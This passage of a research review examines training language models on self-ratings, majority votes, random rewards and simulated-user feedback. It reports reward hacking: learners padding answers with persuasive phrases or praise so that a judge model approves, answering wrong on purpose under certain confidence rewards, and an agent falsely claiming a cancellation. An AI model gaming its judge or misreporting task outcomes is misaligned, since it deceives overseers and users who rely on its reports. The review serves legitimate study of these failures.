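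Wu and colleagues randomly generated new arithmetic problems so that the model could not rely on memory. Correct rewards then produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced no reliable improvement. This supports the contamination account, but the new problems were also a different kind from those in MATH-500, because they were long calculations with no words to interpret. The correct reward also differed, giving partial credit for close answers because the model almost never got every decimal place right.

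Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that strong models can benefit from random rewards whether or not they have met the test. Suppose a model writes G responses to a question and n of them are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct responses would receive a combined advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

n × (G − n) / G.

Random rewards reduce the total advantage of correct responses to zero on average. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less, which helps explain why its scores fluctuate less during training. This does not explain why the scores rise, because an average advantage of zero does not make correct answers more likely.

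Their experiments are better evidence. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before its training became unstable. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have been exposed to the test problems, did not make similar gains, so contamination alone does not guarantee an improvement. But the Llama result does not rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both the original Llama model and the model that taught it had been exposed to MATH-500.

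In the newest study, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) dispute all three accounts. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of its general training and the other shortly after the start of a further stage on higher-quality material. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the earlier version had written the responses, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must lie in the models. Mao and colleagues argue that training with random rewards can bring out abilities that a model already has but does not reliably use.

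In their most striking result, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but that was the best of 16 runs. The average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained an average of only about 0.4 points. The 80% is probably not a measurement fluke, and the model from that run may well do as well on a second test. But the training run itself was lucky, so a developer who repeated the procedure once should expect a result much closer to 13.5% than to 80%. Finding the best run also required an answer key, which the random rewards were meant to make unnecessary. With responses written by the later version itself, the gains were less concentrated in one run. The best run reached 57.0%, and the average gain was 13.7 points.

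Some of the original 21.4-point gain may not have been an improvement in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when its input uses the standard chat format. Without that format, the untrained model already scored about as well as it did after training, so much of the apparent gain came from getting used to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers of this kind. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

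Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The dispute affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies they surveyed use a Qwen model. They recommend testing more than one model family, using problems written after the model was trained, and including a run with random rewards for comparison. By that comparison, 7.7 of the 29.1 points Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained depended on rewarding the right answers.

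## Models that rate their own work

A random reward says nothing about whether an answer is right, yet training on one can raise a test score. An improvement after training on a model's own ratings is therefore not enough to show that the ratings were accurate. Self-ratings do usually carry some information, and they come in four forms:

- In a written verdict, the model reads its own attempt and states whether it succeeded, as the airline agent did with its false cancellation and as the agent did in Kongsilp's year-long self-judging run.
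- Confidence is a number, which the model either states or which a program computes from the probabilities of its words.
- For agreement, the model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct.
- A separate copy of the model can act as judge. The copy either stays frozen as it was before training or changes along with the learner.

None of these involves checking the outcome. Ten copies of the airline agent could read the same conversation and agree that the flight is cancelled, even though the booking is still active. If the agent looks up the booking again before giving its verdict, it has evidence from the database.

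### Why a model might judge itself well

One argument for self-rating is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Factoring a large number takes a long search, but multiplying the factors to check them is quick. Similarly, a model may notice a mistake in a finished solution that it could not reliably avoid while writing it.

The other argument is that agreement across attempts can reveal the right answer even when a single attempt is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Over many attempts, voting will almost always pick the right answer because the errors are split among the six wrong ones.

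*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues (2024), made the idea popular. Their model wrote several answers to each request, scored them itself, and then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scored answers. Because the judge was the model being trained, the researchers hoped each round would improve both its answers and its judging, and reported that it did. Much of their evidence that the answers had improved came from another language model's preferences.

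There are two main objections to having a model rate its own work. The judge shares the learner's mistaken beliefs, so it tends to miss the errors the learner makes most consistently. Training also rewards the learner for changing the judge's verdict without changing the outcome. The learner can do this by altering the judge, if the two share weights, or by learning to write what the judge accepts.

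### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority-vote training shows the first problem in its simplest form. The model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 70 of them the model gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer with probability 0.7. Its mean accuracy is

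(70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3) / 100 = 58%.

If the vote always picks the likelier answer, training makes that answer more and more probable until the model gives nothing else.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 70 questions | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the 30 questions | 30% | 0% |
| Mean accuracy | 58% | 70% |
| Share of answers rewarded | 70% | 100% |
| J of the reward over all answers | 0.34 | 0 |

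The 12-point rise is a gain of 21 points on the first group minus a loss of 9 on the second. Before training, the model answered the 30 harder questions correctly in three attempts out of ten, so a reward based on an answer key could have reinforced those correct answers. After training, it never answers them correctly, so even a perfect verifier would have no correct answers to reward.

Most of the gain was available without training. If the original model answers each question 15 times and reports the majority answer, it is right about 95% of the time on the first group and 5% on the second, or 68% overall. Training mainly teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by majority vote.

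The size of the gain depends on what the model knew at the start. If the likelier answer is right on a share *s* of the questions, with the same probabilities as above, accuracy changes by

*s* − (0.3 + 0.4*s*) = 0.6*s* − 0.3.

The change is +12 points when *s* is 0.7 and −6 points when *s* is 0.4. The reward rises from 70% to 100% in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell them apart.

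Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result as a proposition that they call "Model Collapse". If *y\** is the model's most probable answer to a question and only the most common sampled answer earns a reward, the probability of *y\** converges to 1 as training proceeds. If *y\** is wrong, the result is reward hacking. *Co-RL* (2026) gives a formula for the case of two answers, where *p* is the probability of the right one:

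rate of change of *p* = η × *p*(1 − *p*) × G(*p*).

Here η sets the speed of learning, and G(*p*) is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. A model tends towards certainty in the right answer if it starts at 0.51, and in the wrong answer if it starts at 0.49.

These results rest on assumptions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves a similar theorem by assuming that the majority answer never changes during training, which holds when the model samples enough answers each time. With small samples, chance can put the second most likely answer ahead. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens. In their example, with ten possible answers, the top two close in probability, and eight samples per step, the second most likely answer wins in 30% of runs. Luck in the first few votes usually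 decides which answer wins, and after that each vote widens the lead. They also trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions switched to another answer.

The penalty on minority answers grows with the size of the majority. Under the advantage formula for groups of responses, answers in a 70% majority get an advantage of about +0.65 and the others get −1.53. At 99%, the figures are +0.10 and −9.95. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this imbalance as a cause of collapse, since a rare answer receives a very large penalty even when it is right. Keeping the model close to its original version limits the damage. According to *SIMIT* (2026), training tied to a fixed reference model still pushes a correct minority answer below its starting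 probability, but more updates alone do not keep lowering it.

A model's answers can also agree without depending on the question at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and receive the full reward each time. In the example of 100 questions, accuracy would then fall far below the initial 58%.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority-vote training often works well. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500. Its score rose from 63.6% to 67.8% with majority-vote rewards and to 67.4% with a common method that used the correct answers. A majority vote over four answers from the untrained model scored 66.2%. Two other models showed the same pattern, with majority-vote training scoring within a point of the method that used correct answers. The paper also reports that performance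 collapses if training on the vote continues, so these results come from a stage of training when the vote still helped.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why a wrong vote may do less harm than the example of 100 questions suggests. The example treats each question separately, but real training adds up the changes from many questions and applies them to one shared set of weights. When they measured batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest.

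Wrong majority votes matter if they push the model's weights in a common direction. Suppose a batch has 77 wrong majorities, each pushing the weights by one unit. Together they push the weights by 77 units if they all point the same way, but by only about 9, the square root of 77, if their directions are unrelated. On five models from two families, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of majority voting were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. The average update pointed in the same direction as one based on correct answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, they calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with wrong majorities.

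The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share according to a rule destroyed it. The rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. A widely held misconception acts like this rule because it produces related errors on many questions. An airline agent's habit of treating a sent confirmation as a completed cancellation does the same.

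Wilson and colleagues also found that wrong majority answers on new problems became right about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. They cite an earlier experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the vote from 66.4% to 85.2%. That experiment is weak support because it used Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where random rewards also produced a large gain.

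Their findings are compatible with the locked answers that Hwang and colleagues observed. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 problems at each step, so no single problem had much influence, and they warn that errors can build up when training returns to the same problems. Hwang and colleagues studied a method that trains repeatedly on the questions it is trying to answer. Even in the favourable setting, the model trained on correct answers did better than the one trained on majority votes when each answered new problems by majority vote. Majority-vote training had mainly made single answers more consistent.

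Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the signal by measuring the share of steps in each solution at which the model already favoured the answer it went on to give. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that share averaged 0.82 for correct solutions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. A model trained on this measure and a few related ones scored about as well as one trained on correct answers. But if a model has firmly learned something false, it could also favour a wrong answer from the first step.

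### Persuading the judge

When the verdict is written, the learner can influence the judge through the text the learner writes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After each solution, the same model read the problem and the solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close behind an otherwise identical run that rewarded answers matching the key.

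When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people answering a survey to agree with whatever a question suggests. A developer who had stopped at 90% would have had a good model, but could not have relied on the same reward for further training.

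Freezing the judge did not solve the problem. A judge that changed with the learner and a frozen copy of the original model gave similar results, which suggests that the learner was mostly finding what the judge would accept, and could do so without the judge changing. Accuracy also began to fall under two frozen judges from other model families. Averaging the scores of four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The learner found patterns that most of the judges accepted.

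Showing the judge the true answer on a small share of the training problems did help. The answer appeared next to the solution, and the learner's instructions stayed the same. Accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training when the judge saw true answers on 10% of problems, and it fell only slightly with 1%.

An invented example shows how so few problems with visible answers could matter. Suppose a persuasive wrong solution raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 when the true answer is hidden. When the judge can see the answer, the wrong solution receives 0.001 and an honest correct one receives 0.99. Because the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the wrong solution gains about 0.095 by persuading the judge on an ordinary problem, but scores about 6.9 less than the honest one on a problem with a visible answer.

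| Problems with a visible answer | Average gain from persuading | Average loss from being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.69 |

At 1% the loss nearly cancels the gain, and at 10% it is eight times the gain. The learner cannot avoid the loss by behaving well only on the problems with visible answers, because it cannot identify them. A rare check would have less effect if the reward were 1 or 0. The experiment used one small model and problems with whole-number answers, so it does not show that 1% would be enough elsewhere.

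*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a larger system. The Qwen team trained a model to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, such as the text on a terminal screen. A separate language model scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The model being trained began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the scoring model's instructions. These phrases raised the score, although a real terminal would not have produced them.

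The team responded by passing only the marked prediction to the judge, so that the learner's reasoning could not influence the score. It also told the judge which parts of the output had one correct form and needed an exact match. Finally, it added a fixed program that checked some predictions and gave either no points or full marks, and it weighted the judge's score and the program's nine to one.

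Written verdicts can still be useful when an answer key measures the wrong thing. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on problems with the correct answer attached, then tested them with a random answer attached. The model rewarded for matching the key had learned to justify whatever answer it was given. Another model was rewarded when its solution was judged to lead logically from the question to the answer, even if the answer was wrong. It got over 80% of the test problems right despite the false answers.

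In a further experiment, adding the model's own judgment of whether an answer followed from the supplied text raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a test of faithfulness to such texts, but lowered it from 62.1% to 57.0% on ordinary reading questions. Much of that drop came from one set of questions, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

A model may also score its own work too highly even if it was never trained to persuade, a tendency researchers call self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models could score their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing, self-preference grew along with that ability.

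The comparison with human ratings is essential, because a model that prefers its own summaries may write better ones. Self-preference is a bias only when the judge favours its own work over equally good work. In training, self-preference does most harm when some answers look more typical of the model than others, because the typical ones then get higher scores whether or not they are right.

Using a different model as the judge removes the most direct form of self-preference. But models trained on similar material may still share preferences and errors, as the failure of Rentschler and Roberts's panel suggests.

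Self-rating also appears in company reports, where it can affect what people believe about a system. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. If those models tend to credit Claude with work that people directed, the 26% is too high. The rise could still be real, but only if the models applied the same standard to the work of both months. People could test both points by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

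### When confidence can be trusted

A model's confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A developer can then send the doubtful cases to a person. Rewarding confidence directly does not produce calibration, because a model whose reward equals its stated confidence earns the most by always claiming 100%. Wilson and colleagues also tested a reward based on the model's internal certainty and found that it pushed the weights in a measurably worse direction than majority voting did.

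Calibration requires a reward that depends on both the confidence and the result. Let *c* be the stated confidence and *p* the true chance that the answer is right. If the reward is *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one, the expected reward is

*p* × *f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) × *g*(*c*).

A reward is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its probability of being right, *p*. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, gives −(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. When *p* is 0.7, a model averages −0.21 if it states 0.7, −0.25 if it states 0.5, and −0.30 if it states 1.

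The Brier score works for a weather forecaster, who cannot control whether it rains. A language model chooses both its answer and its confidence, so it can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*).

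The usual repair adds a point for a correct answer. If *k* is the weight of the Brier score, a model that answers as well as it can and reports its confidence honestly expects

*p* − *k* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *k* = 1 this equals *p*², which is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right, so trying always gives a better average score than failing on purpose. With *k* = 2 it equals *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence scores 0.

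Tan and colleagues tested this on questions about supplied texts. They removed two texts at random from each question's set, so some of the needed information was often missing. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answers plus Brier score, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
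| Correct answers plus Brier score, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The heavier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Sometimes the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With *k* = 2, accuracy fell to almost nothing on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. The formula therefore shows when a model could gain by failing on purpose, but not whether training will lead it to do so.

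According to Tan and colleagues, a safe reward meets three conditions:

1. Greater confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
2. Stating the true chance of being right gives the highest expected reward.
3. The expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of being right.

Rewarding only correct answers passes a weaker version of this test, since it never favours a wrong answer, but it gives the model no incentive to report uncertainty. Of the safe rewards tested, this one generally left models the most overconfident. With *k* = 1, the model's confidence was well calibrated on the mathematics problems examined in most detail.

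All of these rewards need someone or something other than the model to judge whether the answer was right. The experiments used an answer key. If the model's own verdict replaced the key, a proper scoring rule would train the model to predict that verdict. An airline agent that approves 95% of its false confirmations would learn to give them 95% confidence. This would accurately predict its own approval, even though the bookings were still active.

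## Experiments that change only the source of feedback

To measure the harm a feedback signal does, a researcher has to keep the task and the starting model the same and change only the signal. Two preprints from November 2026 come close to this. Kongsilp let different judges choose the lessons for copies of the same small model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forecast what happens when a robot pushes an object, using either comparisons between possible outcomes or the outcomes themselves (*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, 2026). Nobody has replicated either study.

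### Five ways to choose a lesson

Kongsilp's first experiment used the simulated shop and the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The simulated user could see the purchase and gave a plain reply, using one fixed kind of sentence for each result, but stayed silent 20% of the time. Four conditions used different judges: the true outcome, the user's stated verdict, the model's review of its own attempt (self-judging), and the same review with the user's comment added. In a fifth condition, the model learned nothing.

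Each condition had five runs, but one self-judging run crashed. The table shows scores out of 100 on shopping tasks that the model never trained on.

| Judge | Mean score on day 14 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| User's stated verdict | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| Self | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Self, with the user's words | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| No learning | 14.2 | 2.2 |

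The self-judging models averaged 55 after a week, or 45 with the user's words, but by day 14 all nine had fallen below their day-7 scores. A developer who ended the trial after a week would have seen a large improvement and no sign of the decline. The review prompt stated the most important fact, which was what the model had bought or that it had bought nothing. Even so, 17–47% of the lessons the self-judging models accepted were failures.

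More time did not help when the feedback came from self-judging and the user's words. Kongsilp ran five models this way for a year. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. One model that learned from the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on.

One possible cause was that new lessons overwrote old ones. The nightly training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the fixed model. Kongsilp therefore tried four adapter designs, including some that froze earlier learning. Scores fell with all four, from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14. Theory predicts a similar decline when a model's own majority vote sets the reward, but these models gave written verdicts, and the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

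The comparison with the true outcome is flawed because only the other judges allowed retries. When one of them rejected an attempt, the model got one retry with a hint, and a successful retry provided both a lesson and a pair for preference training. Part of the gap between 63 and 27 may therefore come from the retries or the extra training, and no run combined the true outcome with retries to test this. The comparison between self-judging and the stated verdict is cleaner because both allowed retries.

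### Polite give-ups

A judge that changes with the learner can drift along with it, so Kongsilp also tried the separate model that reads users' reactions. This model was the same size as the learner and stayed frozen throughout. With the plain user, its first version did fairly well. Four of five runs ended between 34 and 59 on day 14, and the fifth ended at 6.

The next experiment used a more realistic simulated user, which could praise, complain, settle for a product, move on without comment or give up politely. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote the user's words. With a second version of the reaction reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 that the true outcome produced. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered.

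In one of the collapsed runs, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reaction reader scored the attempt 100 out of 100, with 0.92 confidence, and it became a lesson. All five failed attempts that the three collapsed runs learned from on the first night ended the same way.

These lessons did so much damage because they showed the model giving up politely, which taught it to end without buying. An untrained model usually browsed the shop until it ran out of steps, and good lessons taught it to press "Buy Now". In the 12 shopping runs that had collapsed by day 14, across all the experiments, the model completed a purchase in 4% of test tasks, compared with 19% for an untrained model. The shopping scores therefore mostly measure whether the model finishes a purchase, which it can learn or unlearn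 from a handful of examples. A subtler skill, such as matching products to requests, might not change as quickly.

The number of collapses also depends on how Kongsilp designed the user. When the model bought nothing, this user gave up 50% of the time, before an adjustment for personality. Since an untrained model fails to buy in about 80% of tasks, the user would give up after roughly 40% of the model's first attempts. A user who complained more and gave up less would have given fewer misleading thanks.

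### Asking first whether there is a verdict

The third version of the reaction reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and gives a score only if it is. Sarcasm, hedging, thanks for the effort, silence and moving on without comment do not count as clear verdicts, so the model learns nothing from them.

On reactions recorded in the previous experiment, the second version counted 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 1.0% for the third. The third version also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. This test somewhat favours the third version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the earlier failure and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers conversation.

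The third version made the error rarer, but one of its five runs still fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with an average of 63 with the true outcome.

When Kongsilp extended the runs to 60 days, the four good ones fell to between 9 and 22, while the runs that learned from the true outcome stayed at about 62. Over the whole period, only 2–10% of the four models' lessons were failures. But these models received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the runs that learned from the true outcome, because clear approval was rare.

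Too few lessons may explain the decline. Kongsilp doubts this because runs with the first version had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for 14 days. That is weak evidence, since the third version's runs were also doing well on day 14 and nobody followed the earlier runs past that day. He proposes a better test, which would limit the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

A larger model might still mistake polite dissatisfaction for approval. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training examples for the third version mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

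### Thanks for bookings the customer cannot see

The shopping user always knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp's last experiment used the later version of the airline test, which also covers retail and telecom. In this version, the customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, cannot see the company's database. The model practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and telecom tasks appeared only in the tests. The lessons were chosen using either the true outcome or the third reaction reader, with three runs for each judge and model size.

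Only 20% of the conversations that the reaction reader accepted had succeeded. It usually read the customers correctly, but many of them sincerely thanked the agent for tasks it had not completed. The table gives the share of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed before and after the 30 days.

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (not practised) | All test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
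| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| Reaction reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |

The difference is clearest in the airline tasks, where all three runs with the true outcome ended at 35% and the runs with the reaction reader ended at 6%, 0% and 0%. Before any training, the reaction reader had approved failed airline tasks more often than completed ones, so it is not surprising that learning from its choices did the most harm there.

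Selecting lessons by the true outcome also lowered the overall score, even though every lesson was a success. About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the small model succeeded more often, although the training set had more than twice as many retail tasks. Kongsilp suggests that this imbalance improved performance on airline tasks at the expense of other tasks. The fall in the telecom score fits this explanation, but the retail change is small enough to be noise, and no run tested a more balanced set.

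No run in this experiment had retries, so the comparison between judges is cleaner than in the shop, but it is also smaller. With three runs per judge, the final gap between 4% and 13% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The fall from 23% to 4% is better supported (p = 0.03), although no untrained model took the same tests over the 30 days for comparison.

The smaller model did not collapse in the same way. Its overall score fell from 21% to 15% with the reaction reader and from 21% to 13% with the true outcome. With the reaction reader, the smaller model's three runs accepted 212 conversations in total and the larger model's accepted 232, so it is doubtful that the smaller model avoided collapse because it learned from few conversations, as Kongsilp says. About 80% of the accepted conversations were failures for both models, so the share of failures alone cannot explain why only the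 larger model collapsed.

### How much the failed lessons explain

Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower scores on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. It was −0.61 after Kongsilp left out the runs with the true outcome, which all had perfect lessons and high scores.

Part of this correlation is circular. Bad lessons can make a model fail, but a model that has already collapsed produces almost only failures, so any lesson it accepts is likely to be bad. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures only weakly predicted the final score. The first-night lessons are better evidence because all the models started from about the same level. Six of the seven runs that learned from a failure that night collapsed.

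All of these users were simulated, and simulated users differ from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the original *τ-bench* and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. GPT-4o, one of the models, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The simulated customers also tended to rate the agent more favourably. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, likewise found simulated users unreliable on the retail tasks, where they made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

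Real customers might therefore thank an agent for fewer failures than Kongsilp's simulated customers did. But people in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged that 70.6% of the conversations the test scored as failures were successes, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to simulations. Errors that later audits found in the test's tasks and scoring may explain some of those disagreements.

### Why comparisons do not reveal frequencies

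The customers in Kongsilp's customer-service runs did not know the outcome. Shi and colleagues examined a case where the judge knew exactly what happened and always answered truthfully. They trained a language world model, which describes what may follow an action and gives each possible outcome a probability. The judge compared two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what happened.

A common way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which developers often use to train reward models. It gives each option a score and uses the scores to predict which option will win a comparison. If the scores are the probabilities that the world model gives to outcomes *i* and *j*, then

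P(*i* beats *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

Suppose that half the flights on a route leave on time, half leave two hours late, and none leave one hour late. The judge compares two predictions at a time and picks the one closer to what happened. Between "on time" and "one hour late", "on time" wins when the flight leaves on time and "one hour late" wins when it leaves two hours late, so each wins half the comparisons. The other two pairs also split evenly. "One hour late" therefore does as well as the other two predictions, even though it is never right.

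The formula can match these results only by giving all three outcomes the same probability.

| Departure | How often it happens | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 50% | 33.3% |
| One hour late | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two hours late | 50% | 33.3% |

The model now predicts a one-hour delay on a third of flights, although such delays never happen. The judge made no mistakes, and the formula fits the comparisons perfectly. More comparisons would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong probabilities.

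Someone who knows the judge's rule can still recover the right answer. "On time" beats "one hour late" only when the flight leaves on time, so its 50% win rate is also the share of flights that leave on time. Likewise, "two hours late" beats "one hour late" only when the flight leaves two hours late, so the other 50% of flights leave two hours late and none leave one hour late.

Earlier theory is consistent with this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when every pair is equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by their average chance of beating the others. In the flight example, that chance is one half for all three. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) showed that the method recovers how often one option beats another if the formula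 can represent those win rates, and otherwise finds the closest fit. Neither result guarantees correct frequencies, because winning a comparison is a different event from happening in the world.

### The simulated robot push

Shi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that pushes an object on a table. For each situation, they ran 80 variants of the push and counted how often each of 12 events followed. The model they started with was already accurate, and its estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on layouts it had not seen.

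They then trained copies of this model in four ways and measured how much probability each copy gave to events that had not occurred in any of the 80 variants. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Training | Probability on events that never occurred |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.8% |
| Comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry formula | 39.0%, 43.1% |
| Same comparisons, with the judge's rule built in | 0.5%, 0.6% |
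| Actual outcomes | 0.4% |
| Control with nothing new to learn | 1.1% |

Across different amounts of feedback, Bradley-Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto events that never occurred. None of the other three methods put more than 1.4% there. The second and third rows are the most important to compare because they used identical feedback and differed only in the formula. The feedback therefore contained enough information, and the error came from how the standard formula used it.

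Before training, Shi and colleagues calculated that the formula should lead to a figure of 37.9%. The results came close to it, and using 64 times as much feedback as in the smallest test did not bring the model back towards the truth. This makes an unlucky training run an unlikely explanation.

After training, the model still picked the most likely event in about 94% of situations, compared with 95% before. Training did more harm to decisions that depended on the size of a probability. In one situation, the model estimated a 36.7% chance of a hazard when the true figure was 20%. If the robot kept its old rule for refusing risky pushes, it wrongly refused about 13% of them, up from 1.7%.

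Adjusting the rule to the new probabilities removed most of this loss, but finding the right adjustment required true outcomes, which the comparisons were meant to replace. The loss was also smaller in a fairer version of the test. Four of the 12 events in the original test were physically impossible, and all four counted as hazards. After Shi and colleagues removed them and retrained the models, Bradley-Terry training still put about 29 points more probability on events that never occurred than the method that used the judge's rule did. But the average loss from bad decisions was below 1 point on the study's scale.

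Some events may have seemed never to occur only because 80 variants were too few to include them. With 252 variants per situation, the figures for Bradley-Terry training fell to 34.0% and 36.9%, so the shortage of variants explains only a small part of the effect. The study used one language model, one simulated task and a judge whose rule the researchers knew exactly. They did not test the method with a rule estimated from a real judge's choices, nor did they test versions of preference training that keep the model close to its starting point.

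The result is also narrower than the paper's title may suggest to someone who trains chatbots. A reward model only has to score better replies above worse ones, so its scores don't need to match how often something happens. The distortion matters when a system treats those scores as probabilities, such as when an airline agent estimates the chance that a customer will miss a connection.

### What the two studies have in common

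Both studies found that honest feedback can teach a model something false. The customers sincerely thanked the agent, and the judge of the robot pushes always chose the outcome that was closer to the truth. Checking users for dishonesty or asking judges to be more careful would not have prevented either failure.

In customer service, the missing information has to come from the company's records, whereas in the robot study, a formula that used the judge's rule recovered it from the existing comparisons.

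The sizes of the two effects can't be compared. Kongsilp's 19-point fall is in the share of tasks a model completed, while the 33 to 43 points in the robot study are probability a model assigned to the wrong events. A forecasting model can misassign probability this way and still choose the most likely event nearly every time. The results also differ on whether training on true outcomes is enough. It kept the robot forecasts accurate, but in customer service it left the larger model worse overall than before, because most of the successes came from one kind of task.

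## Random assignment and counterfactual comparison

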